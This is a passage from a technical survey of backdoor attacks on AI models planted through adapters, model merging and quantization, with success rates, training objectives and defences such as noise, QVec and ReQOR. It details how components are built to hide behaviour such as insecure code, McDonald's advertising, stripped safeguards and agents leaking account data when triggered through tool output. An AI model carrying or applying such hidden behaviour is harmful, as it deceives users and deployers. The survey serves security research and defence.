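Here $s_p$ measures how similar the trigger's representation is to that of "cat", and $s_n$ measures how similar it is to that of "car". Both range from −1 to 1. Training reduces the term, which pulls the trigger towards "cat" and pushes it away from "car", until the model treats the trigger as a request for a cat. The method also gives the poisoned pictures extra weight in the early steps of drawing, when the overall shape emerges.

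The researchers tried replacing the car with a cat, a dog and a plane, and for each they generated 5,000 pictures with the trigger and 5,000 without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged what the triggered pictures showed. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, and pictures of ordinary cars kept most of their quality. Giving the new term too much weight exposed the attack, because the model then drew cats for plain "car" as well.

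A second set of adapters imitated six artistic styles and produced violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing pictures when the prompt contained "high-quality". These backdoors worked 75 to 88% of the time. People who generate images often load several adapters at once, so the researchers tested four backdoored ones loaded together. The object backdoors still worked 92% of the time and the style backdoors 66%, but the pictures matched ordinary prompts less well.

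People often type "high-quality" in their prompts, so a backdoor triggered by it would soon activate. But someone who asks for a high-quality oil painting and gets a picture of gore will probably delete the adapter and complain. Lyu and colleagues suggest advertising and political propaganda as possible uses, and these would need much subtler changes than turning a car into a cat.

### Which attacks would be worth the trouble

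For the attack to work, people must use the adapter, and the trigger must occur when they do. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues treat both conditions as outside the attacker's control. They assume both will be met because people readily try new adapters and almost any phrase can serve as a trigger. That assumption is reasonable for showing that an attack is possible, but it leaves open whether anyone would think the attack worth the effort.

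It is hard to make a tampered adapter popular on its merits. *JailbreakLoRA* points out that people choose an adapter for its skill. Training it for an unrelated purpose tends to interfere with that skill. An attacker can instead copy somebody else's good adapter, but still has to attract users to the copy, perhaps through a lookalike name or inflated download counts.

Brand promotion looks unprofitable at this scale. Suppose an adapter gains 200 users, more than most models on Hugging Face get, and each asks 1,000 questions, one of which concerns the trigger topic. At the 85% rate from the 2024 experiments, the brand would appear in 170 answers. An advertiser could buy that much attention for very little money, without risking a scandal. Promotion looks more profitable with a medical adapter, where one recommendation might lead to years of purchases, or with an image adapter that has a million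 downloads.

Slanted political answers have the same problem of scale, and the published examples are blatant. When asked about Joe Biden's favourite sushi, a backdoored model in *LoRATK* replied that he had no discernible taste or preferences in any area of life. A gentler slant would be harder to notice but would also persuade fewer people. Some attackers may simply want to hurt someone. Liu and colleagues worry about role-play adapters that encourage self-harm in people who run them privately, where no company monitors the conversation.

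An attack that inserts insecure code needs far fewer successes, since a single hole in the right company's software could be worth a great deal. The trigger could be the name of a programming interface, which programmers type in their normal work. However, the attacker may never learn where the flawed code ended up, and a reviewer may remove it before it can be exploited. If the adapter instead gets the victim to run a download command, the victim's machine contacts the attacker's server, so the attacker learns where the attack worked. Liu and colleagues describe an attack called TrojanPlugin, in which an adapter that helps with shell commands inserts a download command. The person behind the tampered GGUF files of November 2026 sought a similar result by editing chat templates.

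Adapters that act as filters may be the most promising for attackers, who can supply the trigger themselves. Lelle's injection detector is one example. Chen and colleagues backdoored another, an adapter that judges whether content is safe, so that it passed harmful material 82% of the time when a fixed sentence was present. Without the sentence, it wrongly passed 7%, compared with 5% for the clean adapter, a difference few deployers would notice. The attacker would still have to guess which services use the filter, but could easily send the same sentence to thousands of them.

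## Merges that inherit a backdoor from one component

People merge whole models as well as adapters, and the merged model can inherit a backdoor from any component. Merging appeals to people with little money because it needs no training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *RogueMerge* that merged models have regularly topped a public leaderboard for open language models. They give the example of a Japanese maths model whose makers picked components from Hugging Face for their skill in Japanese and mathematical reasoning. Picking components by skill would not have revealed a backdoor in one of them.

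Many ordinary backdoors don't survive merging, though, because whoever does it usually shrinks each component's changes before adding them together. Since 2024 researchers have found several ways around this, first with image classifiers and then with language models. All of the attacks below are laboratory work.

### Why merging dilutes a backdoor

Task arithmetic, the simplest common merging method, uses the same scale $\lambda$ for every component, so that $\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_i \Delta_i$. Each $\Delta_i$, called a task vector, is the change that fine-tuning made to one component. Whoever merges the models chooses $\lambda$, usually 0.3 for components with different skills, regardless of how many there are.

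Take a classifier that reads traffic signs by giving every possible label a score and choosing the highest. Suppose the base model, shown a speed-limit sign with the attacker's trigger on it, scores "speed limit" 5 points above "stop". The attacker fine-tunes the model so that the trigger adds 8 points to "stop". On its own, the tampered model answers "stop" by a margin of 3. In a merge with a scale of 0.3, the trigger adds only 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points, so "speed limit" still wins by 2.6. The backdoor needs a scale above 5/8, or 0.625. (This assumes that scores change in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true, and that the other components leave these two scores alone.)

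Merging weakens legitimate skills by the same factor as the backdoor, but the base model often favours the right answer already, so a weaker effect can be enough to produce it. The backdoor needs a stronger effect because it has to override that answer.

In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) measured the dilution on image classifiers built from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written labels. They merged six classifiers, one of which had an ordinary backdoor triggered by a small patch of pixels. The patch worked every time on that classifier alone, but only 5% of the time on the merge. The best of the four older attacks they tried reached 21%. The merge averaged 76.5% accuracy across the six tasks, compared with 59% for the base model.

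Dilution is not a reliable safeguard, however. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged two backdoored image classifiers with four clean ones by task arithmetic, and the two backdoors still worked 86% and 100% of the time. They used a different attack, TrojViT, whose triggers also produced the attacker's answer on clean classifiers for the same two tasks, in 42% and 24% of cases. This may be why the backdoors survived merging so well. In the traffic-sign example, such a trigger would start less than 5 points behind.

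### How BadMerging gets round the scale

BadMerging deliberately uses a trigger that already pushes the base model towards the wrong answer. The attacker can design this trigger without knowing the merging scale or the other components. If the trigger patch alone cuts the lead of "speed limit" from 5 points to 1, the 2.4 points that the backdoor still adds after merging are enough to change the answer.

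The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker searches for a patch that makes the base model assign as many pictures as possible to the target class. Ideally, the attacker would run this search on the merge of everyone else's components, but they don't have it. The base model is a good substitute because fine-tuning on different tasks changes the weights in almost unrelated directions. Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.042 between task vectors, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

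In the second stage, the attacker fine-tunes a classifier to respond to this patch. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the label whose text is closest to those features wins. As the scale of the attacker's component rises from 0 to 1, the features of a triggered picture move from roughly where the base model puts them to roughly where the attacker's model does. Both ends can lie inside the target class while the points between them fall outside it, since the boundaries between classes are curved. The attacker therefore trains on mixtures of the two:

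$$
F = p\,V_{\text{adv}}(x_t) + (1-p)\,V_{\text{base}}(x_t)
$$

Here $x_t$ is a picture with the patch on it, $V_{\text{adv}}$ and $V_{\text{base}}$ are the image encoders of the attacker's model and the base model, and $p$ is a random number between 0.1 and 1, redrawn at every step. Training penalises the model whenever $F$ falls outside the target class. The attacker can therefore prepare for a range of scales without knowing which one the victim will use.

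With a patch covering 1% of the picture, the attack worked 98% of the time when the attacker's component was a classifier for CIFAR100, a standard set of everyday pictures, and almost 100% of the time when it was a classifier for another set, ImageNet100. Four other ways of merging gave similar results, and the merged model's accuracy on pictures without the patch barely changed.

The attack needed both stages. On CIFAR100, the second stage, backdoor training, succeeded 22% of the time without the specially designed patch, and the patch succeeded 18% of the time without backdoor training. With another merging method, the patch alone reached 52%. Part of the attack therefore exploits a weakness in the originator's model, and removing the tampered component would not fix that weakness.

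### Attacks on another contributor's task

In those experiments, the attacker contributed a classifier for everyday pictures and caused mistakes on that same task. BadMerging can also cause mistakes on a task that someone else contributed. The attacker again supplies the CIFAR100 classifier, an honest developer supplies one for traffic signs, and the merged model classifies a speed-limit sign bearing the trigger as a stop sign.

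This is harder because the attacker has never seen the traffic-sign data. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the name of the target class and has five pictures of it. They used 300 randomly chosen class names in place of the real names of the other classes. The model already classifies the five pictures as the target, so a patch has nothing to change. The researchers therefore cropped the pictures and altered the pixels imperceptibly until the model misclassified them, then designed a patch that made the model classify them as the target again.

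The trigger patch covered 1.5% of the image. Across target classes from five tasks and five merging methods, the attack succeeded between 89% and nearly 100% of the time. It works only if the merge includes a task with the target class, so the attacker has to guess which tasks people will want to combine. For a driving model, "stop sign" would be a sensible guess.

### Cheap fine-tuning is enough

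BadMerging's attacker updates all of the image encoder's weights, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *LoBAM* that using LoRA, the lower-compute method behind most adapters, cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 57% on the attacker's own task and from 98% to 35% on another contributor's. LoRA moved the weights only about a twentieth as far from the base model as full fine-tuning did, or less, so little of the change remained after merging shrank it.

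LoBAM restores the lost strength by training two cheap versions of the same classifier, one with the backdoor and one without, and publishing

$$
\theta_{\text{upload}} = \theta_{\text{clean}} + a\,(\theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}})
$$

The difference in brackets is mostly the backdoor, because both versions of the model have the same ordinary skills. The attacker multiplies this difference by $a$, which is between 4 and 10. Multiplying the whole backdoored model instead ruined the attack, which succeeded less than 1% of the time once the factor exceeded 2.

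On large CLIP classifiers, LoBAM succeeded 95 to 100% of the time with three merging methods and 71 to 90% of the time with a fourth, AdaMerging, which learns a separate scale for each component from unlabelled data. Measuring the upload's distance from the base model would not have exposed the attack, because at $a = 6$ that distance was 57, compared with 62 for a clean, fully fine-tuned classifier.

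### Language models

Language models don't compare image features with fixed text labels as CLIP does, and BadMerging failed completely when Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried it on them. Their own attack, *Merge Hijacking*, also isolates a backdoor by subtraction. They fine-tuned the base model on four small text datasets, once with clean examples and once with a fifth of them poisoned, and took the difference between the two models' weights. They then randomly deleted many of the values in that difference, keeping larger ones more often, and scaled up the rest. After adding these to the base model, they trained it on the task it would be advertised for.

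The rare word "MG" triggered the backdoor, which made the model reply "merging". After merging, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, while an ordinary backdoor's success rate on Llama fell from 100% to zero. In the main Llama test, the backdoored merge was 74.4% accurate at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, compared with 77.8% for a clean merge. Its accuracy on the other two tasks was within a point of normal. The LoBAM attack could match the success rate on Llama, but only at a strength that left the uploaded model unable to do its advertised task, so nobody would have chosen it for a merge.

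Most of these tests were short classification tasks in which the attacker needed only one fixed word in reply. Zhang, He and colleagues report in *RogueMerge* that Merge Hijacking and LoBAM perform poorly when the attacker wants longer text. A language model writes one token at a time and each token influences the next, so a small disturbance from merging can grow until the reply no longer resembles what the attacker intended. This is compatible with the earlier test results because a one-word reply gives errors little chance to build up.

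RogueMerge therefore trains the tampered component inside simulated merges. It looks for a change $\Delta_{\text{atk}}$ that minimises

$$
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,c,\,\epsilon}\;\ell\big(\theta_{\text{base}} + c\,\Delta_{\text{atk}} + \epsilon,\; (x, y)\big)
$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ the reply the attacker wants and $\ell$ the model's error in producing it. The scale $c$ varies at random, and $\epsilon$ stands for whatever the other components add. During training, Zhang and colleagues choose the most damaging $\epsilon$ within a limit instead of a typical one. This raised the success rate of backdoors from 20% to 100%. A version that weakened the merged model's safeguards against harmful requests went from 20% to 80%.

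### Components that look harmless alone

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, split the backdoor between components so that testing each one before merging would not reveal it. At each training step, they combine the components into a trial merge. They train the trial merge to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, and the separate components to give the correct one.

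The tests covered image classifiers, BERT (a small language model used here to classify text), and two larger language models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B. Before merging, the trigger produced the attacker's answer no more often than random guessing would. After merging, it did so close to 100% of the time. Existing detectors did not reliably identify the components. Training took about five hours for a pair of the smaller models and 24 hours per dataset for the larger ones, on two data-centre graphics cards.

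The attack only works if the victim merges the attacker's components with each other. To encourage this, an attacker might publish a maths model and a French model under different accounts and recommend the combination in a tutorial. In tests with the smaller models, the backdoor also survived when the merge included clean components.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack, TrojanMerge, in which harmless components merge into a harmful model. Let $H$ be a weight change that removes a language model's safeguards. The attacker gives one component the change $H + R$ and the other $H - R$. Averaging them cancels $R$ and leaves $H$. The attacker must find an $R$ that hides the effect of $H$ in each component while preserving that component's ordinary abilities.

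The merged models answered 72 to 85% of harmful requests with harmful content, compared with 2 to 24% for merges of the unaltered models. On its own, one altered Llama 2 component answered 26% of harmful requests, up from 3% before the change, and a Llama 3 component went from 1% to 23%. Li and colleagues regard the altered components as comparably safe, but anyone who ran the same test on the original would notice the increase. TrojanMerge also has no trigger, so an ordinary safety test of the finished merge would expose it, whereas a model with one of the backdoors in *From Purity to Peril* would pass that test unless the tester happened to use the trigger.

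### Defences while merging

Dilution can also help the defender. In 2024, Arora and colleagues proposed merging a suspect model with others to weaken or cancel out any backdoors. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) that the success of this method depends heavily on the trigger. They merged one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones for the same task, at a scale of 0.1. An ordinary fixed patch then worked less than 1% of the time, while BadMerging's specially designed patch worked 27% of the time on CIFAR100 and 84% on ImageNet100.

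In this defence, the defender trains two classifiers, one with a backdoor triggered by a plain white square and one without it, and subtracts the second's weights from the first's to get a "backdoor vector". Subtracting this vector from the merged model's weights also weakens backdoors planted by other people, because different backdoors change the weights in partly similar directions. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or target.

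Yang and colleagues look for the harmful weights instead. For each task, their method disturbs the pictures in a way that imitates an unknown trigger, then finds the weights that respond most strongly. It resets those weights to the base model's values. It also resets weights where the components interfere with each other. The search requires unlabelled pictures from every task.

The table sets these beside three general defences that Yuan and colleagues tried against Merge Hijacking. Those three work on the finished merge.

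| Defence | Tested on | What it needs | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting suspicious weights (Yang and colleagues) | Image classifiers | Unlabelled data for every task | 71% → 64% | 85.9% → 85.2% |
| Subtracting a home-made backdoor (Pawlak and colleagues) | Image classifiers | Any dataset on which to train one | 84% → 67% | 85.9% → 85.5% |
| Rewording every input (Yuan and colleagues) | Language model | A second language model | 100% → 38–45% | Down by up to 2 points |
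| Replacing suspicious words in the output (Yuan and colleagues) | Language model | A clean reference model running alongside | 100% → 0% | Down by 9 to 28 points |
| Retraining and pruning (Yuan and colleagues) | Language model | 100 clean examples per task | 100% → 100% | Down 3 points to up 1 |

Yang and colleagues' 64% is the average for two backdoors with very different results. One backdoor's success rate fell to 43%, about the rate at which its trigger misled a clean classifier, while the other still worked 86% of the time. Their method did better when four of the six components had backdoors, cutting the average success rate from 45% to 34%.

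Subtracting a home-made backdoor also lowered BadMerging's success rate on CIFAR100, from 27% to 21%, but results there varied by about 12 points between runs, so the drop could be chance. Pawlak and colleagues also built a stronger attack by combining several versions of a backdoor and keeping only the weights that every version changed in the same direction. On ImageNet100, this attack succeeded almost 100% of the time with or without the defence.

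In the table, replacing suspicious words stops the backdoor completely, but only because the backdoor always gave the same odd reply. When the backdoor instead flipped the model's answer to the wrong label, it still worked about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that standard defences against RogueMerge, the newest attack, either failed or made the model much less useful.

Wang and colleagues recommend checking the merged model itself, which is sensible because their backdoor appears only there. But the person checking still has to find a trigger they know nothing about.

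### Who is responsible for a merge

The makers of that Japanese maths model trained none of its components. If one had carried a backdoor, they would have unintentionally published a harmful model. A volunteer who unknowingly compresses a backdoored model also spreads harm by accident, but that backdoor was already active. With a split backdoor, the harmful behaviour doesn't exist until an unsuspecting person merges the components.

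It may also be hard to work out who meant harm. If a merged model misreads traffic signs, people will first suspect whoever supplied the traffic-sign component, although an attacker using BadMerging could have planted the fault through a classifier for everyday pictures. Once somebody has found the trigger, the person who made the merge can rebuild it without any training, leaving out each component in turn to see when the backdoor weakens or disappears. With a split backdoor, removing either of the attacker's components could make it disappear, and the accused publisher could point out that their component passes every test on its own.

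It seems fair to expect people who merge models in good faith to publish the exact version of every component and the scale they used, however the law treats them. Others need this information to repeat the merge, but most models on Hugging Face don't name even one parent. It is harder to say how much testing to expect. The person who makes a merge is the first who could test the combined model, but many people merge models because they can't afford to train one, and a serious search for an unknown trigger could cost far more than the merge.

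## Models that turn harmful when quantized

Quantization can activate hidden behaviour in a single model, much as merging activates a split backdoor. An attacker publishes full-precision weights that behave well in tests, and the harmful behaviour appears when somebody quantizes them. Most quantization attacks need no trigger in the input, so the quantized model can misbehave for anyone who uses it. Pruning, which deletes weights to save space, and fine-tuning can also activate hidden behaviour.

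### The room that rounding leaves

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. If the values on the list are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. Anyone who has the full-precision model can move a weight from 0.16 to 0.24, and the quantized file will not change.

Changing one weight without changing its rounded value hardly matters, but a model has billions of weights. If part of a model adds up 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1 and multiplied by a weight that rounds to 0.2, the total after quantization is always 200. At full precision, it can be anything from 150 to 250, depending on the exact weights. Two models can therefore behave differently at full precision and still become the same quantized model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that some difference is possible whenever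 at least one weight that affects the output can change without changing its rounded value.

Real formats fit the list to the model. Three simple ones, LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, divide the weights into blocks. In each block, the software finds the largest weight, ignoring minus signs, and calls its size $s$. It divides every weight in the block by $s$ and rounds the result to the nearest entry in a fixed list $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ between −1 and 1. A weight $w$ rounds to entry $\alpha_j$ if it lies between the halfway points to the neighbouring entries:

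$$
s\,\frac{\alpha_{j-1}+\alpha_j}{2} \;<\; w \;<\; s\,\frac{\alpha_j+\alpha_{j+1}}{2}
$$

With $s = 1$ and entries at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, this again gives the range 0.15 to 0.25. (The entries at the ends of the list have a neighbour on only one side.) The range depends on $s$, so an attacker who wants to keep the quantized model unchanged must not change the largest weight in each block.

### Hiding the harm in three stages

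Quantization rounds a range of weights to the same value. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, were the first to use this against language models, building on earlier attacks on image classifiers. They first fine-tuned a model to be harmful both at full precision and when quantized. They then quantized it and calculated the range in which each weight would still round to the same value. Finally, they trained the full-precision model on good examples to remove the harmful behaviour, moving any weight that left its range back to the nearest edge. For example, if a weight's range ended at 0.25 and a training step would take it from 0.24 to 0.27, they set it to 0.25.

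The published model then behaves well, but quantizing it produces exactly the harmful model from the first stage. To cover several formats at once, the attacker keeps each weight within the overlap of the ranges allowed by those formats. This guarantees that the harm returns after quantization, but the researchers had to test whether the ranges were wide enough to hide it beforehand.

One target was StarCoder-3b, a model that writes code. The researchers measured how often its code was free of security holes, using prompts that invite four common Python vulnerabilities. The original model wrote secure code 70.5% of the time. The tampered one did so 82.6% of the time at full precision, but only 2.8% of the time after LLM.int8() quantization, and 5.6% and 7.2% in the other two formats. The test covered only the vulnerabilities the tampered model had learned to produce, so these figures don't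 show how often its code is insecure in general. They are still alarming, because a company looking for a model that writes secure code would have had good reason to prefer the tampered one. Its general coding score also gave little sign of the tampering. It scored 23.6% at full precision and 19.8% after LLM.int8() quantization, compared with 20.2% for the original.

The same method produced a version of Gemma-2b that mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of its answers at full precision and in up to 74.7% when quantized. Another version refused 0.73% of ordinary requests at full precision and up to 39.1% when quantized, giving plausible reasons.

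The attack needed the permitted ranges. When the researchers repaired a smaller StarCoder model without them, the training also removed the harm from the quantized version. Enforcing the ranges added 18 minutes to a repair that otherwise took 66. Phi-2 was an easier target than StarCoder-1b because it has more large weights, which makes $s$ larger and the ranges almost twice as wide. The security gap between the full-precision and quantized versions reached 80 points on Phi-2, compared with 56 on StarCoder-1b.

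### Why GGUF seemed safer

The 2024 method doesn't work on k-quants, the most widely used family of formats for quantized GGUF files. LLM.int8() takes its scale from one weight, which an attacker can leave alone. A k-quant format searches for a good scale using all the weights in a small block of 16 or 32. It stores each weight $x_i$ as a whole number $Q_i$ and looks for the scale and offset that make the total rounding error small:

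$$
\sum_i \omega_i \big(x_i - (Q_i \times \text{scale} + \text{offset})\big)^2
$$

Here $\omega_i$ makes some weights count more than others. The software tries slightly different scales, rounds the weights again for each scale and keeps the best result. It then also rounds the scales and offsets, across a larger block of 256 weights. Changing one weight can therefore change the scale and how neighbouring weights round. An attacker can't calculate a separate safe range for each weight, so it was reasonable to hope this complexity would offer some protection.

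Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that the attack can work even if the range allowed for each weight only usually preserves its quantized value. They quantized the harmful model, converted it back to full precision and compared each weight with its original value. If a weight of 0.17 came back as 0.20, they let it move only between 0.17 and 0.20 during retraining. Moving a weight towards the value it already rounds to reduces its rounding error, so it will usually round to the same value again.

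The attack can still fail if the quantization scale shifts. The researchers therefore froze the largest and smallest weights in each small block, along with the small blocks that determine the values shared across the larger block. This left roughly 75 to 82% of the weights free to move. In a four-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, the planted advertisement for McDonald's appeared in 4.7% of answers without freezing and 78.1% with it. The attack worked although only about 80% of the stored weights stayed the same, even with the stored scales and offsets unchanged.

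People often publish a model in several GGUF sizes, and an attacker can't know which one a victim will choose. Covering them all is difficult because the attack lets each weight move only between its original value and its rounded value. If a weight of 0.17 becomes 0.20 in one format and 0.16 in another, those ranges share only 0.17, so the weight can't move. The researchers widened the smaller ranges in both directions, accepting that more weights would round differently. This let one tampered model target nine k-quant formats, from two to six bits, at once.

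Tests on three models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results. The table shows the results for a single tampered version of Llama built to target all nine formats.

| Behaviour | Original | Tampered, full precision | Tampered, nine quantized formats | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3–44.4% | 88.7 points |
| Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% | 85.0 points |
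| Ordinary requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% | 30.1 points |

At full precision, the tampered model scored within half a point of the original on MMLU, a general knowledge test. In further experiments, the hidden behavior was answering harmful requests. Llama 3.2 3B answered 10.3% of them before tampering. After tampering, it answered none at full precision and 75% once quantized to four bits.

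The attacks worked less well on GPTQ, a different format that uses sample text to adjust its rounding. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the McDonald's attack failed, and only 1.1% of quantized answers contained the name. But the code attack partly worked, reducing the share of secure code from 96.0% to 42.6%.

### An innocent person makes the harmful file

With GGUF, someone other than the attacker can produce the harmful file. The attacker publishes a fine-tuned model at full precision, perhaps with an excellent security score. A volunteer who likes the score converts the model to GGUF and uploads the files under their own name. A company downloads one of them, and its product starts recommending McDonald's, as the attacker intended.

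When the company investigates, it will find that the original model passes every test and the volunteer's file doesn't. The natural conclusion is that the volunteer tampered with the file. If the volunteer has recorded the exact version of the model, the tool and the settings, they can defend themselves by showing that repeating the conversion produces the same harmful model. Without that record, they may struggle to prove that they did nothing wrong.

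Checking where the file came from doesn't help the company much. The file is a faithful copy of the published weights, so a comparison like the one Bin Adil and Aamir made with Mistral would show a close match. Making its own GGUF file would be a sensible precaution against a dishonest volunteer, but here it would activate the attack. A quantized copy of the originator's own release is safer, if the originator is trustworthy, because an outside attacker has had no chance to prepare those weights. Fine-tuned models and merges from people the company knows nothing about are the most dangerous.

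For the simple formats, the deployer may quantize the model instead of a volunteer, by downloading the full-precision version and turning on a single setting when loading it. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) ran the same tampered files on two servers that differed only in this setting. The full-precision server behaved normally, while the four-bit server carried out the attack in every test.

An attacker could also tamper with the quantization software, which would put every model it processes at risk. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) mention such attacks in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* but exclude them from their proposed defence. An attacker may not need to alter the base model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that requires only a disguised adapter, so a quantized copy of a trusted release may not be safe once a stranger's adapter is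 added.

### Stronger attacks in 2026

To plant the advertisements and refusals in 2024, Egashira and colleagues trained models only to give the harmful answer, without directly making the good answer less likely. In January 2026, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, trained on the two answers together. The main part of their training objective for planting the harm is

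$$
\max\big(0,\; a\,L_{\text{harmful}} - b\,L_{\text{good}} + m\big)
$$

where each $L$ measures how unlikely the model finds that answer to a given prompt, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed positive numbers. The expression reaches zero only when the good answer has become less likely than the harmful one by a margin that depends on $m$. An additional term keeps the harmful answer likely in itself. When repairing the full-precision model, the researchers swap the roles of the two answers and keep the weights within their permitted ranges, as before.

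On Llama 3.2 3B, the new method put McDonald's into 69–76% of quantized answers, depending on the format, compared with 23–25% for the 2024 method. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 18–25% to 63–73%. The success rate for harmful requests rose from 82–89% to 94–96%, although the researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. One test on a smaller Llama model took about seven minutes on eight data-centre graphics cards.

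The tampering lowered the full-precision model's MMLU score from 62.3% to between 58.4% and 59.4%, which somebody comparing the model with the original might notice. Song and colleagues tested only LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4, and leave open whether the method would work on GGUF.

A different attack, by Zhan and colleagues, exploits the quantization scale. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes how the attacker plants unusually large weights so that other weights round to zero. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 1 and the step is 0.1. If the attacker adds a weight of 10, the step grows to 1, and a weight of 0.2 that would have stayed at 0.2 now rounds to 0. The attacker can use this to delete parts of the model that kept it well behaved.

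The victim's choice of quantization format still matters. Dardini and colleagues tampered with two translation models so that, once quantized, they swapped friend and enemy when translating English military messages into Ukrainian. Neither model did this at full precision. In the two formats tested, one model swapped 56% and 82% of these terms, and the other 83% and 85%. When the researchers prepared the first model only for eight-bit quantization, it swapped 84% of the terms in that format and 46% in NF4, but only 5% in FP4, although NF4 and FP4 both use four bits. The second model, prepared the same way, swapped 86% in the eight-bit format and about 5 or 6% in every four-bit format.

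These were single runs with artificial messages, so the exact figures may not be reliable. They still suggest that an attacker who guesses the wrong format may achieve very little, so it matters that *Mind the Gap* covered nine formats at once.

### Testing the quantized file

The obvious precaution is to test the exact file that will run. Egashira and colleagues recommended this in 2024 and urged platforms such as Hugging Face to check how models behave when quantized. Dardini and colleagues point out that such a test would have exposed the tampering in every one of their experiments. A deployer who can run both the original and quantized versions can also ask them the same questions and look for systematic differences.

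The test questions have to cover the subject where the model misbehaves. A standard coding test checks only whether a program works, so it would have passed the quantized StarCoder model that almost always wrote insecure code. Somebody would probably notice within minutes that a model keeps mentioning McDonald's, but detecting insecure code requires a dedicated security test. Each quantized version also has to be tested separately, because the nine quantized copies of one Llama model behaved quite differently from each other.

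An attacker can make testing much harder by making the harmful behavior depend on a trigger as well as quantization. Liu and Yan did this with models that act as agents. When they first applied the 2024 method directly, the quantized agents made about five tool calls where one was needed, which would have made them useless and obviously faulty. Liu and Yan then planted the backdoor in only about the first two-thirds of the model's layers and limited the repair, which left the ability to call tools largely intact.

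The tests covered six models of between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, each with three backdoors. At full precision, none of the backdoors worked even when the trigger was present. In the quantization format where each worked best, they succeeded 76 to 100% of the time. Without the trigger, the backdoor that called an unwanted tool never activated, even after quantization, and another that put a marker into the details of a tool call activated at most 13% of the time.

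The trigger can come from text that a tool returns to the agent, rather than from the user. When the researchers tested this on the 9-billion-parameter model, the quantized agent carried out the attack in all 30 trials, and the full-precision agent in none. In a simulated banking task, the quantized agent copied private account details into an outgoing payment.

A company could compare the full-precision and quantized versions of such an agent on thousands of ordinary requests and find almost no difference. Liu and Yan still consider this comparison the best place to look, but they recommend also searching for unknown triggers. Checking the full-precision weights can't replace the comparison, because the tampered model matched a clean one to three or four significant figures on the statistics they examined, such as how many weights lay close to a rounding boundary.

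### Defences that change the weights

Another defense is to disrupt the rounding that the attacker planned. The simplest way is to add a small random number to every weight before quantizing. A weight of 0.24 might become 0.26, which rounds to 0.3 instead of 0.2. If enough weights round differently, the quantized model is no longer the one the attacker prepared.

The amount of noise matters a lot. Egashira and colleagues tested three levels on a tampered Phi-2 model that, without noise, wrote secure code 18.5% of the time after LLM.int8() quantization. Noise with a typical size of 0.0001 raised this only to 32.6%. At 0.001 it rose to 97.5%, with no loss of coding ability. At 0.01 the code was almost always secure, but the quantized model's coding score fell from 43.6% to 13.8%.

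Noise also works as a defense for k-quants, though the right amount varies between models. In *Mind the Gap*, a noise level of 0.001 was best for Qwen2.5 3B, while 0.0001 was enough for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.001 noticeably damaged it. The researchers chose these levels by measuring how well each one stopped an attack they already knew about, which a volunteer can't do without knowing whether a model has been tampered with.

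The method from Yang, Tsai and Yu, called QVec, replaces the random noise with a deliberate push. It measures how far rounding moves each weight, then moves the weight part of that distance the other way before quantizing:

$$
W' = W - \alpha\,\big(Q(W) - W\big)
$$

Here $W$ is the original weights, $Q(W)$ their rounded values and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a weight of 0.24, which normally rounds down to 0.2, becomes 0.252 and rounds up to 0.3. A weight of 0.21 becomes 0.213 and still rounds to 0.2. The correction changes the rounding only of weights near the edges of their rounding ranges. If weights are spread evenly, a little under a quarter of them will round the wrong way. This is likely to disrupt an attack but also makes the quantized model less accurate.

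Seo and colleagues compared several defences on four models of between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and added one of their own, ReQOR. It gives each part of the full-precision and quantized models the same input and records how their outputs differ, using 50 harmless prompts. It then finds the directions in which the outputs differ most and adds a small correction to the quantized model:

$$
f_{\text{repaired}}(z) = f_Q(z) + \big(f_F(z) - f_Q(z)\big)P
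$$

where $z$ is the input to one part of the model, $f_F$ and $f_Q$ are the full-precision and quantized versions of that part, and $P$ keeps only the chosen directions. The correction has the same form as a LoRA adapter but needs no training. In three representative cases, correcting a single direction in each part of the model was enough to stop the attack completely.

The table gives each defence's worst result against three rounding attacks, including the 2024 and January 2026 attacks. The success rates are averages over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. The last column gives the average for the attack that plants large weights in the eight cases where that attack worked to begin with.

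| Defence | Highest success of rounding attacks | Change in MMLU score (points) | Success of planted large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 68% |
| Noise of 0.0001 | 48% | +0.5 to +2.7 | – |
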